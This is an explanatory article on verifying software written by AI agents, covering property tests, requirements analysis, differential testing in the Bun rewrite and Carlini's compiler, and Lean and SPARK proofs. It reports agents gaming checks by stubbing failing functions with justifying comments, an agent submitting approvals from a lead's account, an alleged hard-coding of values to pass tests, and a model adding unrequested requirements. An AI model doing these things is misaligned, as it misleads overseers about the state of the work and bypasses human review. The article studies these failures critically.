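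The refund rule can go through the same steps. Suppose the owner reads the draft, realises that a customer could collect $120 in two instalments, and corrects the requirement:

```text
WHEN a refund would bring the total refunded on an order above $100
THE SYSTEM SHALL require a manager's approval
```

1. **State a rule for all inputs.** For any refund and any amount already refunded on the same order, the program asks for a manager exactly when the two add up to more than $100.
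2. **Write the rule as a test.** Kiro uses Hypothesis, a Python tool for property-based testing. The `@given` line describes the inputs to generate:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(amount=st.integers(1, 1000),
       already_refunded=st.integers(0, 1000))
def test_manager_limit(amount, already_refunded):
    expected = already_refunded + amount > 100
    assert needs_manager(amount, already_refunded) == expected
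```

3. **Generate inputs.** Hypothesis tries 100 pairs of numbers by default. If the function still contains `return amount > 100`, it might fail on a refund of $83 when the customer has already received $412.
4. **Shrink the failure.** Hypothesis tries smaller numbers and keeps the ones that still fail. It should end with a $1 refund on an order with $100 already refunded.

The last pair makes the fault easy to see. The total is $101, but the function uses only the $1. A failure on 83 and 412 has the same cause but is harder for an engineer to diagnose.

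The agent may then correct the code itself. According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, it can also ask the developer whether to change the code, the test or the requirement. These tests are optional by default, so a team can finish a feature without running any.

### The agent also writes the rule

If the owner had approved the first draft, the agent's rule would probably have contained the same mistake as its code. Even a correct requirement can lead to a poor test.

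The owner's corrected sentence tells the system when to ask for a manager, but not when to leave the manager alone. Translated literally, it gives this rule:

if already_refunded + amount > 100, then needs_manager is true.

A function that always returns `True` satisfies it, but would make cashiers call a manager for a $5 refund. The test above is stricter because it assumes that the owner meant "only when". That assumption is surely right here, but the agent made it and the owner never approved it.

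The agent also chooses how to generate the random inputs, and a poor choice can hide the error. If it generates only first refunds, `already_refunded` is always zero and the test can't detect the error. A wide range of amounts also makes the error easier to miss. If a tool picked whole-dollar amounts up to $1,000 evenly, about one pair in ten would expose the error, and 100 tests would almost certainly include one. With amounts up to $100,000, only one pair in 1,000 would expose it, and 100 tests would miss it about nine times in ten. Hypothesis doesn't pick evenly, so these figures are only a guide.

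Kiro's developers argue that passing property tests should give people confidence that the code meets the requirements. They acknowledge that a test may fail because the rule or the requirement is wrong. But a mistaken rule often produces no failure, so nobody has a reason to look at it. Kiro helps by linking each rule to its requirement and showing the rule in English. Someone who can't read Python can still check the sentence "at most one direction should have a green signal", but not whether the Python matches it.

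### Looking for faults in the requirements

Lahiri objects that nobody can check prose requirements mechanically. Kiro addresses this with an optional step, described in its *Analyze Requirements*, that looks for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps before the design stage. A language model translates the requirements into logic. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks the translation for these problems.

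Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives an example from an online shop. One rule requires the system to fulfil any order a customer submits if the goods are in stock. Another forbids it from fulfilling an order that the customer has cancelled and the shop has refunded. Each rule is sensible, but no program can obey both if a customer resubmits a cancelled and refunded order for goods in stock. A reader could easily miss this conflict because it only arises in an unusual case.

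To find ambiguities, the model translates the same requirement several times and the solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If some translations of "remove the record" delete the record and others hide it, the user gets a question with two options. If the translations agree, Kiro accepts them, so, as with TiCoder, the user gets no question about a misreading that all of them share.

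The analysis can also add requirements. In a property-management example, the model rewrote three of the five criteria for deleting a property and added three more, one of which blocks deletion if the property has active leases. That is a plausible precaution but also a business decision. A landlord who has sold a building with tenants in it may want to delete the property anyway, and would have to notice the new criterion among the eight to reject it.

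Like Lahiri, Kiro's developers write that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. Yet the tool lets the user hand the questions to a second language model, which picks the answers. This would remove the contradictions from the document, but the model might resolve them in a way the user didn't want.

### Whether people notice mistakes in a draft

This approach depends on the approver noticing what is wrong with the draft. No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors approvers catch in agent-drafted software requirements. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

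*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The researchers had planted mistakes in the messages, and the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, even though they were experts reading about their own field. A shop owner has the advantage of knowing what the shop needs, but has less practice reading requirements than physicians have reading about medicine.

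*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps people inspect requirements. Thirty-four computer engineering students inspected documents for two video games, each with about 40 requirements and 20 planted faults. Each student used ChatGPT for one game and worked alone on the other. They found faults less accurately with ChatGPT and didn't finish faster. Students who began with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions.

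People had written those documents, and the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old. Many of the faults were also in the wording, such as vague pronouns and the passive voice, which a student can find without knowing what the customer wants. The shop owner's problem was a clear sentence with the wrong meaning.

Good writing can make that kind of mistake harder to suspect. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own requirements with a model's rewrites and rated the rewrites higher for clarity and for matching what they meant. Experienced participants reported six content errors, while inexperienced ones reported one. Those numbers are tiny, and the inexperienced group may have received better rewrites, but the difference would fit with novices trusting fluent text too much. Evaluators in *ReqBrain* (2025) couldn't reliably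 tell a trained model's requirements from human ones, so they couldn't have known which to read more carefully.

Teams can have another agent check the draft first. Abdo and Brom (2026) did this in their own projects, described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. One agent wrote each document and another checked it against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving review reports, 15 of 20 documents had a defect that the first review judged serious enough to block them. Some of those findings may have been false alarms, but first drafts evidently need work before anyone signs them off. Six later reviews reported blocking defects in documents that had changed after passing an earlier review, so an approval applies only to the version the reviewer read.

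A reviewing agent cannot fully replace a person. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models assessing requirements were better at avoiding false alarms than at finding real problems, and their answers varied between attempts.

### How closely people read

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven tools. Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most of the tools' users, as opposed to their builders, read the drafts only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read the drafts in full usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together.

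The researchers also examined 266 active GitHub projects. One person had made all the changes in 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history. Bots had written 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. Colleagues may have discussed the files elsewhere, so we can't infer from these figures how many people read them.

Even when a team requires approval, an agent may be the one that submits it. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that began requiring someone other than the author to approve each code change. Of the next 263 changes, 71 went through solely on an approval that an agent had submitted from the technical lead's account. Those approvals were for code, but the same thing could happen with a requirements document.

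People are probably more likely to read a requirements document carelessly if it is long. The median requirements document in the sample had 877 words for Kiro and 1,286 for Spec Kit, and a typical project had 19 specifications. Several interviewees found long agent-written documents hard to read, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure whether people missed more errors in longer documents. Other interviewees said a concise specification was much less tiring to review than code.

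Skimming may also be reasonable. One toolmaker told the researchers that the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria record what people want, while much of the rest of a specification is there for the agent. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. Most interviewees who worked on the criteria or reviewed the agent's tests didn't describe verification as a problem. That is encouraging, but it comes from a few interviews and may only mean that these people were more confident.

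### More planning and documents that go stale

Another objection is that spec-driven development gives people back the work they wanted the agent to do. Interviewees did report spending more time on planning, and one said, "Implementing the actual code is the easiest part right now." Supporters reply that clear requirements prevent rework, and most users avoid the overhead on small jobs by prompting the agent directly.

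Having an agent draft the requirements for a person to sign off saves time but leaves later changes unrecorded. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the specification sets a 30-minute limit on login sessions. If the agent builds a 60-minute limit, the code is wrong. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the specification is wrong. An automatic comparison would find the same mismatch in both cases, so a person would have to remember which number the team chose.

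The researchers found only one recorded change for 74% of both Kiro's and Spec Kit's requirements documents. Some of those documents may still be accurate, and moving a file hides its earlier changes. But a team that treats old specifications as the definition of correctness should first check that somebody has kept them up to date.

### Compared with prompting the agent directly

Nobody appears to have run a good controlled comparison between spec-driven development and direct prompting. Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One preferred direct prompting. A team that compared the two reported on Reddit that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long.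 The team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

Other researchers studied different questions. Taghavi and Bhavani compared two versions of Spec Kit's process. In 128 runs on 32 features, they found that extra checks against the existing code raised quality by 0.15 on a five-point scale, as scored by a language model. Abdo and Brom had no comparison group. Agarwal and colleagues mention a study by Hill of 88,052 proposed code changes, but Hill looked for signs such as linked issues, not for documents from tools like Kiro.

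Agarwal and colleagues suggest that any improvement in the software may come from people working out what they want as they write or correct a specification, rather than from the document itself. They propose an experiment with three groups: one whose agent receives the specification, one that writes a specification but withholds it from the agent, and one that writes none. If the first two did equally well, a team could get the same benefit from any exercise that makes people plan, without maintaining the documents.

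### Writing the specification afterwards

Many people will keep prompting agents directly, and the only record of what they wanted will be a long conversation. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, try to recover a specification from that conversation and the finished code. Their system, built at Meta, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the code change, and writes a specification in ordinary language.
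2. A second agent, which sees neither the conversation nor the finished code, builds the change again from the specification.
3. The system compares the two versions. If the new one falls short, a model can revise the specification and try again.

The score combines three checks:

score = 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + 1 if a judge accepts the result

The tests come from the original session. A model derives the conditions, which are statements about behaviour, from the conversation, the code and the developer's summary, and another agent acts as the judge.

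Paltenghi and Chandra used 72 code changes from one company. They also gave the second agent the summaries that developers had written for their colleagues:

| What the second agent received | Average characters | Distinctive code terms copied | Score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 2,129 | not reported | 4.23 |
| Short recovered specification | 2,117 | 23.7% | 4.81 |
| Standard recovered specification | 6,960 | 38.6% | 5.06 |
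| Recovered specification with code details | 11,836 | 62.6% | 5.55 |

The short specifications scored higher than the developers' summaries, which were almost the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the developers were at a disadvantage because they wrote for colleagues who could also see the code. The longest specifications scored best partly because they repeated pieces of the original program.

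The scores are also less demanding than they look. The session's tests count for half the total, but in 58% of cases they passed even on the code from before the change. The conditions distinguished the two versions much better, since the earlier code never met all of them. Revising the weaker specifications raised the average from 5.06 to 5.74, but the model revising them saw the original code and the conditions that the rebuilt version had failed. The system then graded the new attempt on those same conditions and kept the best score. The 5.74 is therefore closer to a score on visible tests than on held-out ones.

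A bigger limitation is that the system treats the finished code as correct. Paltenghi and Chandra kept only changes where that code passed the tests and met the conditions, and they assume that a session contains enough to show what the developer wanted. Suppose the shop owner asked for approval of refunds over $100, the agent wrote `return amount > 100`, and the owner accepted it after trying one large refund. The recovered specification would probably contain this sentence:

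"A refund needs a manager's approval if that refund is more than $100."

The second agent would write the same function and pass the same tests, and it could score 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Customers could still collect $120 in two instalments. The system can't detect this because the owner never mentioned instalments and the code doesn't handle them.

The sentence could still be useful to the owner because it states in plain English a decision the agent made without asking. The owner might spot the mistake there more easily than in the code. Paltenghi and Chandra hope that people will eventually review specifications like this instead of code. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would catch such mistakes, and the changes in their study had already become part of the company's software.

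## An existing program defines what is correct

AfterVibe treats finished code as correct, which is risky when an agent has just written it. A team rewriting an old program makes the same assumption on purpose, because people already use the program and the team wants the new one to behave the same way. Anyone can run the old program to find out what the new one should do.

Two large projects in 2026 used existing programs and tests to check code written by agents. Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, and checked the result with Bun's existing tests. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on *ImpossibleBench*, had agents write a C compiler and checked it using GCC and other people's test suites.

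### Running the old and new programs side by side

In differential testing, a tool runs two programs on the same input and reports any difference in their behavior. The old program serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to work out the right answers, and the tool can try as many inputs as time allows.

Suppose the shop's refund software is years old and the owner wants it in a new language. The old function contains the misreading from earlier, `amount > 100`, which ignores earlier refunds on the same order. The tool compares the two versions on every whole-dollar refund from $1 to $200, with $0 to $200 already refunded:

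```python
for amount in range(1, 201):
    for already_refunded in range(0, 201):
        if new(amount, already_refunded) != old(amount, already_refunded):
            print("Different:", amount, already_refunded)
```

Here are two possible new versions. One contains a slip, `>=` instead of `>`, and the other is the function the owner always wanted.

| Refund | Already refunded | Old program | New, with a slip: `amount >= 100` | New, as the owner wants: `already_refunded + amount > 100` |
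|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | No manager | No manager | No manager |
| $100 | $0 | No manager | **Manager** | No manager |
| $60 | $60 | No manager | No manager | **Manager** |

The tool finds the slip, which affects 201 of the 40,200 pairs. But it reports 15,050 differences for the version the owner wants, so the better program looks about 75 times worse. An agent told to remove all the differences would put the old bug back.

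Copying the bug may be acceptable for a while. If the team corrects it later as a separate change, any difference that appears during the rewrite is probably a mistake. But somebody still has to know about the bug, and differential testing won't reveal it.

The team also has to choose what to compare. Two good C compilers usually produce different machine code for the same program, so comparing the machine code would flag many differences that aren't bugs. It makes more sense to run the two compiled programs and compare their results. Even then, the results may differ without either compiler being wrong, because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated.

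### Translating Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) blames many of Bun's crashes and leaks on memory that the program freed too early, twice or never. Zig programmers must write most of the clean-up code themselves, while Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner expected a rewrite by hand to take a small team a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime.

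Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same suite could check both versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner chose this suite as the standard and told the agents to keep the Rust code as close to the Zig as possible. He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once:

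1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
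4. Agents ran the tests and saved the error messages from each failure. One agent proposed a fix, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections.

The reviewing agents saw none of the author's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed a block of memory while another library was still using it.

The workflows also went wrong. When Sumner asked for everything to compile, agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the workflow and let the agents redo the code.

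Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The whole suite passed on all six platforms 11 days after the project began, and Sumner merged about a million new lines. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

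Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked that they were running. The team could still have edited tests, and it may have had reason to edit at least one. That test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and required an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the whole file and failed the test. Sumner doesn't say whether the team changed the test or the program.

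### What the tests missed

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected);
```

Zig's `assert` runs the code inside its brackets in every build. Rust removes a `debug_assert!` line from release builds, along with any code inside it, so the release build never added the file. As a result, live reloading broke for some websites under development, though it worked in debug builds.

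Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, but evidently no test did.

One fix turned accidental behavior in the old code into a requirement. UTF-16 text is read two bytes at a time, so a file with an odd number of bytes has one left over. The Zig code ignored the extra byte because of how a helper function rounded its division, while the Rust code crashed. The team changed the Rust code to ignore the byte too. That is surely better than crashing, but Bun now treats such damaged files the way the old program did without anyone having compared the alternatives.

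Outsiders found a different kind of fault within days of the merge. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a report that one of Bun's functions let supposedly safe Rust code keep using memory after the program had released it. Rust does not define what happens next. Ordinary tests can still pass, because the released memory often holds the old data and the program may give the right answer. Bun's team now checks a growing part of the code with Miri, a tool that detects such errors while the code runs. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) reports 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, though some of those faults may have been in the Zig version too.

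Bun's first stable release in Rust, version 1.4.0, came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) labelled at least 14 of the bugs fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less had timed out early. Version 1.4.0 also contained a lot of new work, so the translation may not have caused all of the regressions.

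### Whether a suite that missed old bugs can approve new code

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) objects that Sumner relies on a test suite that had already failed. Kelley created Zig and is hardly neutral about a prominent project leaving it, but he has a point. Tests that let so many bugs through in the Zig code are a weak basis for trusting a million lines of Rust that people haven't reviewed.

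The objection is strong for memory errors, because Bun's developers already ran the suite with a tool that detects them and users still got crashes. But a translation mainly has to avoid adding new bugs, and a large suite is better evidence that two programs behave alike than that either is correct. Rust's compiler also made checks that the old suite couldn't. Calling the code "unreviewed" is a little unfair, since Sumner read much of it alongside the Zig original and agents reviewed all of it. Still, no person read every line, and the 19 regressions show that the combined checks were far from complete.

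An outside test supports the claim that the rewrite fixed some old faults. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, reports that it ran the same script on both versions. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. The difference found by this differential test was an improvement, but people had to know that the old behaviour was a leak to recognise that.

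### A compiler checked against another compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking agents to write a new compiler in Rust that would be compatible with GCC and could compile the Linux kernel. The agents had no old source code to translate. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

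The agents chose their own tasks and saved their changes to a shared copy of the code. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, so the last word of InfoQ's title, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is accurate. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He writes that unless the checks are nearly perfect, "Claude will solve the wrong problem." Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that broke working code. He doesn't say whether the agents could edit the tests, but they couldn't have changed what GCC does.

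Zhao and colleagues described the project differently, giving the compiler's length as 186,000 lines and reporting continuous human supervision. Carlini planned to have Claude keep working on the compiler after he published his report, which may explain the extra lines. His description suggests that he supervised the project through its tests and didn't direct each step.

The agents could easily divide up the test suites, because each could take a different failing test. The Linux kernel was harder to divide. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. They knew only that the kernel didn't work, and couldn't tell which of its many files the new compiler had compiled incorrectly.

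Carlini solved this by mixing the two compilers. His tool compiled a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, then checked whether the finished kernel worked. If it did, the selected files were probably fine. If it didn't, the tool switched some of them to GCC and tried again. If exactly one of 1,024 files were bad, switching half of the remaining candidates to GCC each time would find it in ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The method let agents work on different files at the same time. It needed an extra step for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

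The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. It also had faults, many of which Carlini lists himself:

- On ordinary PCs, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. Claude's version of it came to over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part.
- Its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
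- It can't yet replace a normal compiler, and late attempts to improve it often broke something else.

Zhao and colleagues later found that the compiler also accepts many invalid programs. The GCC torture tests contain only valid programs, so they couldn't have exposed this. But GCC rejects invalid programs, so running both compilers on invalid programs would have revealed the difference.

### The claim that the compiler hard-codes values

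Leonardo de Moura makes a harsher criticism in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, saying that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its tests and "will not generalize", but he gives no example. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, independently reviewed the code and was generally impressed. De Moura quotes Lattner elsewhere in his essay and may have had this review in mind, but Lattner's general approval doesn't show whether the compiler hard-codes values.

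The claim that Claude's compiler won't generalise is too strong. It compiles large programs such as the database SQLite, as de Moura himself notes, and it passed most of Zhao and colleagues' held-out tests, while Codex's lookup table passed none. The compiler could still rely on hard-coded values in a few places.

### What makes an old program a good standard

Both projects had unusually good references. Bun's test suite was large, had grown with a product that people used every day, and could run unchanged on the new version. C compilers have public test suites and plenty of open-source code to compile. Most companies that want to replace an old payroll system have nothing comparable, and would first have to write tests or record what the old system does. Agents could help with that, but the recordings would include the old system's mistakes.

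The reference program also has to stay the same during the rewrite. If Bun's team had spent a year on it and kept fixing the Zig version, they would have had to copy every change into the Rust version. They largely avoided this by finishing in 11 days.

Finally, the behaviour that matters has to be visible from outside the program. Compression software suits this method well because anyone can compare the files it produces. De Moura's colleague Kim Morrison began converting the zlib compression library by having the new version pass the old library's tests. The method is less suited to detecting memory misuse, because the old and new programs can produce the same output when only one of them is safe.

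### What the old program leaves undefined

An old program can't define correct behavior for a feature it doesn't have. Bun's team can use Node.js, the most widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, as a second reference for features the two share. *Bun 1.4* (2026) reports that the new version passes 1,517 more of Node.js's tests. Somebody still has to decide how Bun's own new features, such as its image tools, should work.

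Reference programs can also behave differently from one another, sometimes in ways that affect security. When a program connects to a website, Bun checks the site's certificate to make sure it has reached the right site. Bun's `fetch` function used to take the name to check from the request's Host header, if the program had set one. Node.js does the same in its `https` module, but its `fetch` function uses the web address. Bun 1.4.1 switched to the web address because the old default was insecure, especially for programs that let users supply the header. A differential test against the old Bun, or against Node's `https` module, would have reported the security fix as a fault.

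The team therefore added security checks for the new Bun beyond the inherited tests. After the merge, it ran 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. The team also began feeding random inputs to every part of Bun that reads code or data files. 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

A team also has to set separate targets for speed and ease of maintenance. Claude's compiler passed its tests but produced slow programs. Sumner measured Bun as 2% to 5% faster on several common tasks, but Kelley points out that he gave no figure for how long the new code takes to compile. Compile time affects the developers every day, though users would never notice it.

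Maintenance also depends on people understanding the code they inherit. Sumner kept the Rust code close to the Zig version so that his team would recognise it. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers must guarantee some things that Rust's compiler normally checks, and he expects that share to fall as the team reworks the code. Those changes will make Bun less like the Zig version, and the team will have to decide which of the remaining old behaviours to keep.

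People were still responsible for releasing the new code. Sumner himself merged the Rust version, and Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code in June, two months before the stable release. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Carlini released his compiler as an experiment and warned against treating passing tests as proof that the job is done. He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and says the thought of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified is "a real concern".

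## Software proved correct by agents, and what the proofs left out

Comparing a new program with an old one covers only the inputs somebody tries. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but proofs used to take too much work for most software. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took about ten times as long as designing and writing it, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). Agents have greatly reduced that work. The post reports that language models proved a substantial theorem about a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

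In Lean, programmers write the program and the theorem about it in the same language. An agent can then write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel is only a few thousand lines long, so experts can audit it, and nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof. Someone still has to read the theorem, because the kernel establishes only that the program satisfies it. Someone also has to look for shortcuts such as `sorry`, which Lean lets a programmer write in place of a missing proof. ImperialViolet confirmed that the models' proofs didn't contain any.

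### The zlib theorem

Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the zlib library from C to Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* reports that Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved theorems about it. The last step, writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the first, was still unfinished in February 2026. Claude had no special training in proofs and worked with little human guidance.

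The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, looks like this with shorter names:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

If you compress any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompress the result, you get the original data back without an error. In symbols, for all data d and every level ℓ,

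size(d) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d).

Claude chose the size limit, which has nothing to do with the zlib format. Its proof relied on a counter, called fuel, that caps how many steps a function can take, and the size limit was small enough for the proof to work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the size limit. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, though lean-zip may handle them correctly.

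It is less clear who chose the theorem. De Moura writes only that "key properties were stated and proved" and doesn't name anyone who approved them.

### A compressor that changes nothing

Here is another program that satisfies the theorem:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

A compressor that returns its input unchanged never saves any space, and no other program would recognise its output as a zlib file. But compressing and then decompressing data of any size still gives back the original, and the proof is trivial.

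A serious attempt could fail in a similar way. The zlib format ends with a checksum whose most significant byte comes first. If an agent's code both wrote and read those bytes in the opposite order, every round trip would succeed, but other programs would reject the files.

One way to rule this out is to write the format itself in logic. Let valid(c, d) mean that, according to the published standard, the compressed file c represents the data d. Then prove that for every c and d,

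decompress(c) = ok(d) exactly when valid(c, d).

The round-trip theorem then implies valid(compress(d, ℓ), d), so any correct zlib program could open the compressor's files. Senjak (2018) took a similar approach in Coq, another proof language, formalising the standard for Deflate, the compression method inside zlib, and proving that a compressor and decompressor were inverses. Senjak calls the formalisation "well-tested", an accurate term because no proof can compare a formula with a standard written in English.

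A compressor could satisfy both of these theorems without compressing anything, because Deflate allows a file to store data unchanged inside a small wrapper. A theorem can't require every output to be smaller than its input, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so a team would still have to measure how well the program compresses.

De Moura says the existing zlib tests confirmed lean-zip's "behavioral equivalence" with the original. That is too strong, since he argues in the same essay that tests provide confidence and only proofs provide a guarantee. Still, any test that opens a file made by the original zlib would reject a program that returns its input unchanged. Lean-zip also has theorems about its parts, including the codes and checksums it uses, and such theorems can specify more of the format than the final theorem does. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, an instruction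 file for agents doing this kind of work, tells them to first prove exactly which bits the compressor produces.

ImperialViolet's decompressor, for a newer format called Zstandard, shows how tests and a theorem can complement each other. Zstandard uses a table to decode data, but compressed files don't contain the table. They contain only the probabilities of the symbols, and each program builds the table from these by a published method. The theorem established four properties of every table the program builds:

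1. It has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the right number of rows for its probability.
3. Every step in decoding leads to a row that exists.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of that symbol's rows leads there.

Shuffling the table's rows would preserve all four properties but make real files unreadable. The author also tested the program against the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard. Those tests would catch a shuffled table, and the theorem covers the many probabilities that the samples don't.

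### What 105 million runs found

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, because it might have given up if it knew the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known types of zlib fault.

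It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The C original, zlib, has a worse record. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists a recent fix to a zlib function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

The theorems probably account for only a little of this. Lean manages memory automatically and guards against reading outside an array, so a Lean program with no theorems should avoid most of these errors too. The agent's tools also checked mainly for crashes and misuse of memory. They would probably have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing, an error the round-trip theorem rules out.

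The agent did find two faults, and the proofs missed them for different reasons.

The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's size. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. Anyone who can send such a file to a service that uses lean-zip could crash the service.

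Nobody had proved anything about this archive reader, so the fault comes from a missing specification. The round-trip theorem couldn't help because it applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself. The missing specification could have been one short rule that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains. The standard `unzip` program already checks this.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. Numbers in a 64-bit computer wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so the largest possible n gave

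(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into that space. This is a heap overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

No theorem about lean-zip would have exposed this runtime fault, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime does what the language requires. Repairing the runtime protects every Lean program. A rule for lean-zip's archive reader would have stopped the malicious archive from reaching the fault, but other programs could still have triggered it.

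The overflow is in the runtime, which executes programs, and not in the kernel, which checks proofs. It therefore doesn't make the round-trip theorem false, and the post's title is unfair to suggest that the proof failed. But somebody whose server crashes won't care which part of the program was proved correct. The post compares the result with an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisations.

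The developers did warn users about some of the gaps. The project page for kim-em's *lean-zip* lists a security weakness in how it extracts archives and notes that its streaming functions don't limit how much data they produce. A team that sees only the word "verified" could easily miss these warnings.

### A security library in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger project at secunet, a German security company. Agents wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove works out the logical statements that must hold for the code to meet its specification, called proof obligations, and has automatic solvers try to prove them. If a proof fails, the agent gets an error message, often with an input that makes the statement false, and tries again.

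The agents, first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, worked from published standards and wrote the specifications, code, tests and proofs. A supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the specifications but wrote no code or proofs. The finished collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all proved. About a tenth of the obligations belong to one module whose code and specification came from a person.

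The number of obligations reveals little about how much the proofs cover. For most modules, they show only that the program has no run-time errors, meaning that no number overflows, no access falls outside an array and nothing reads a value before the program has set it. The prover excluded these errors for every possible input, but a program without them can still compute the wrong answer. Only a few parts have a proof that their results are right:

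| Module | What the proof covers | Main other check |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (fingerprints of data) | Correct results | Published test values |
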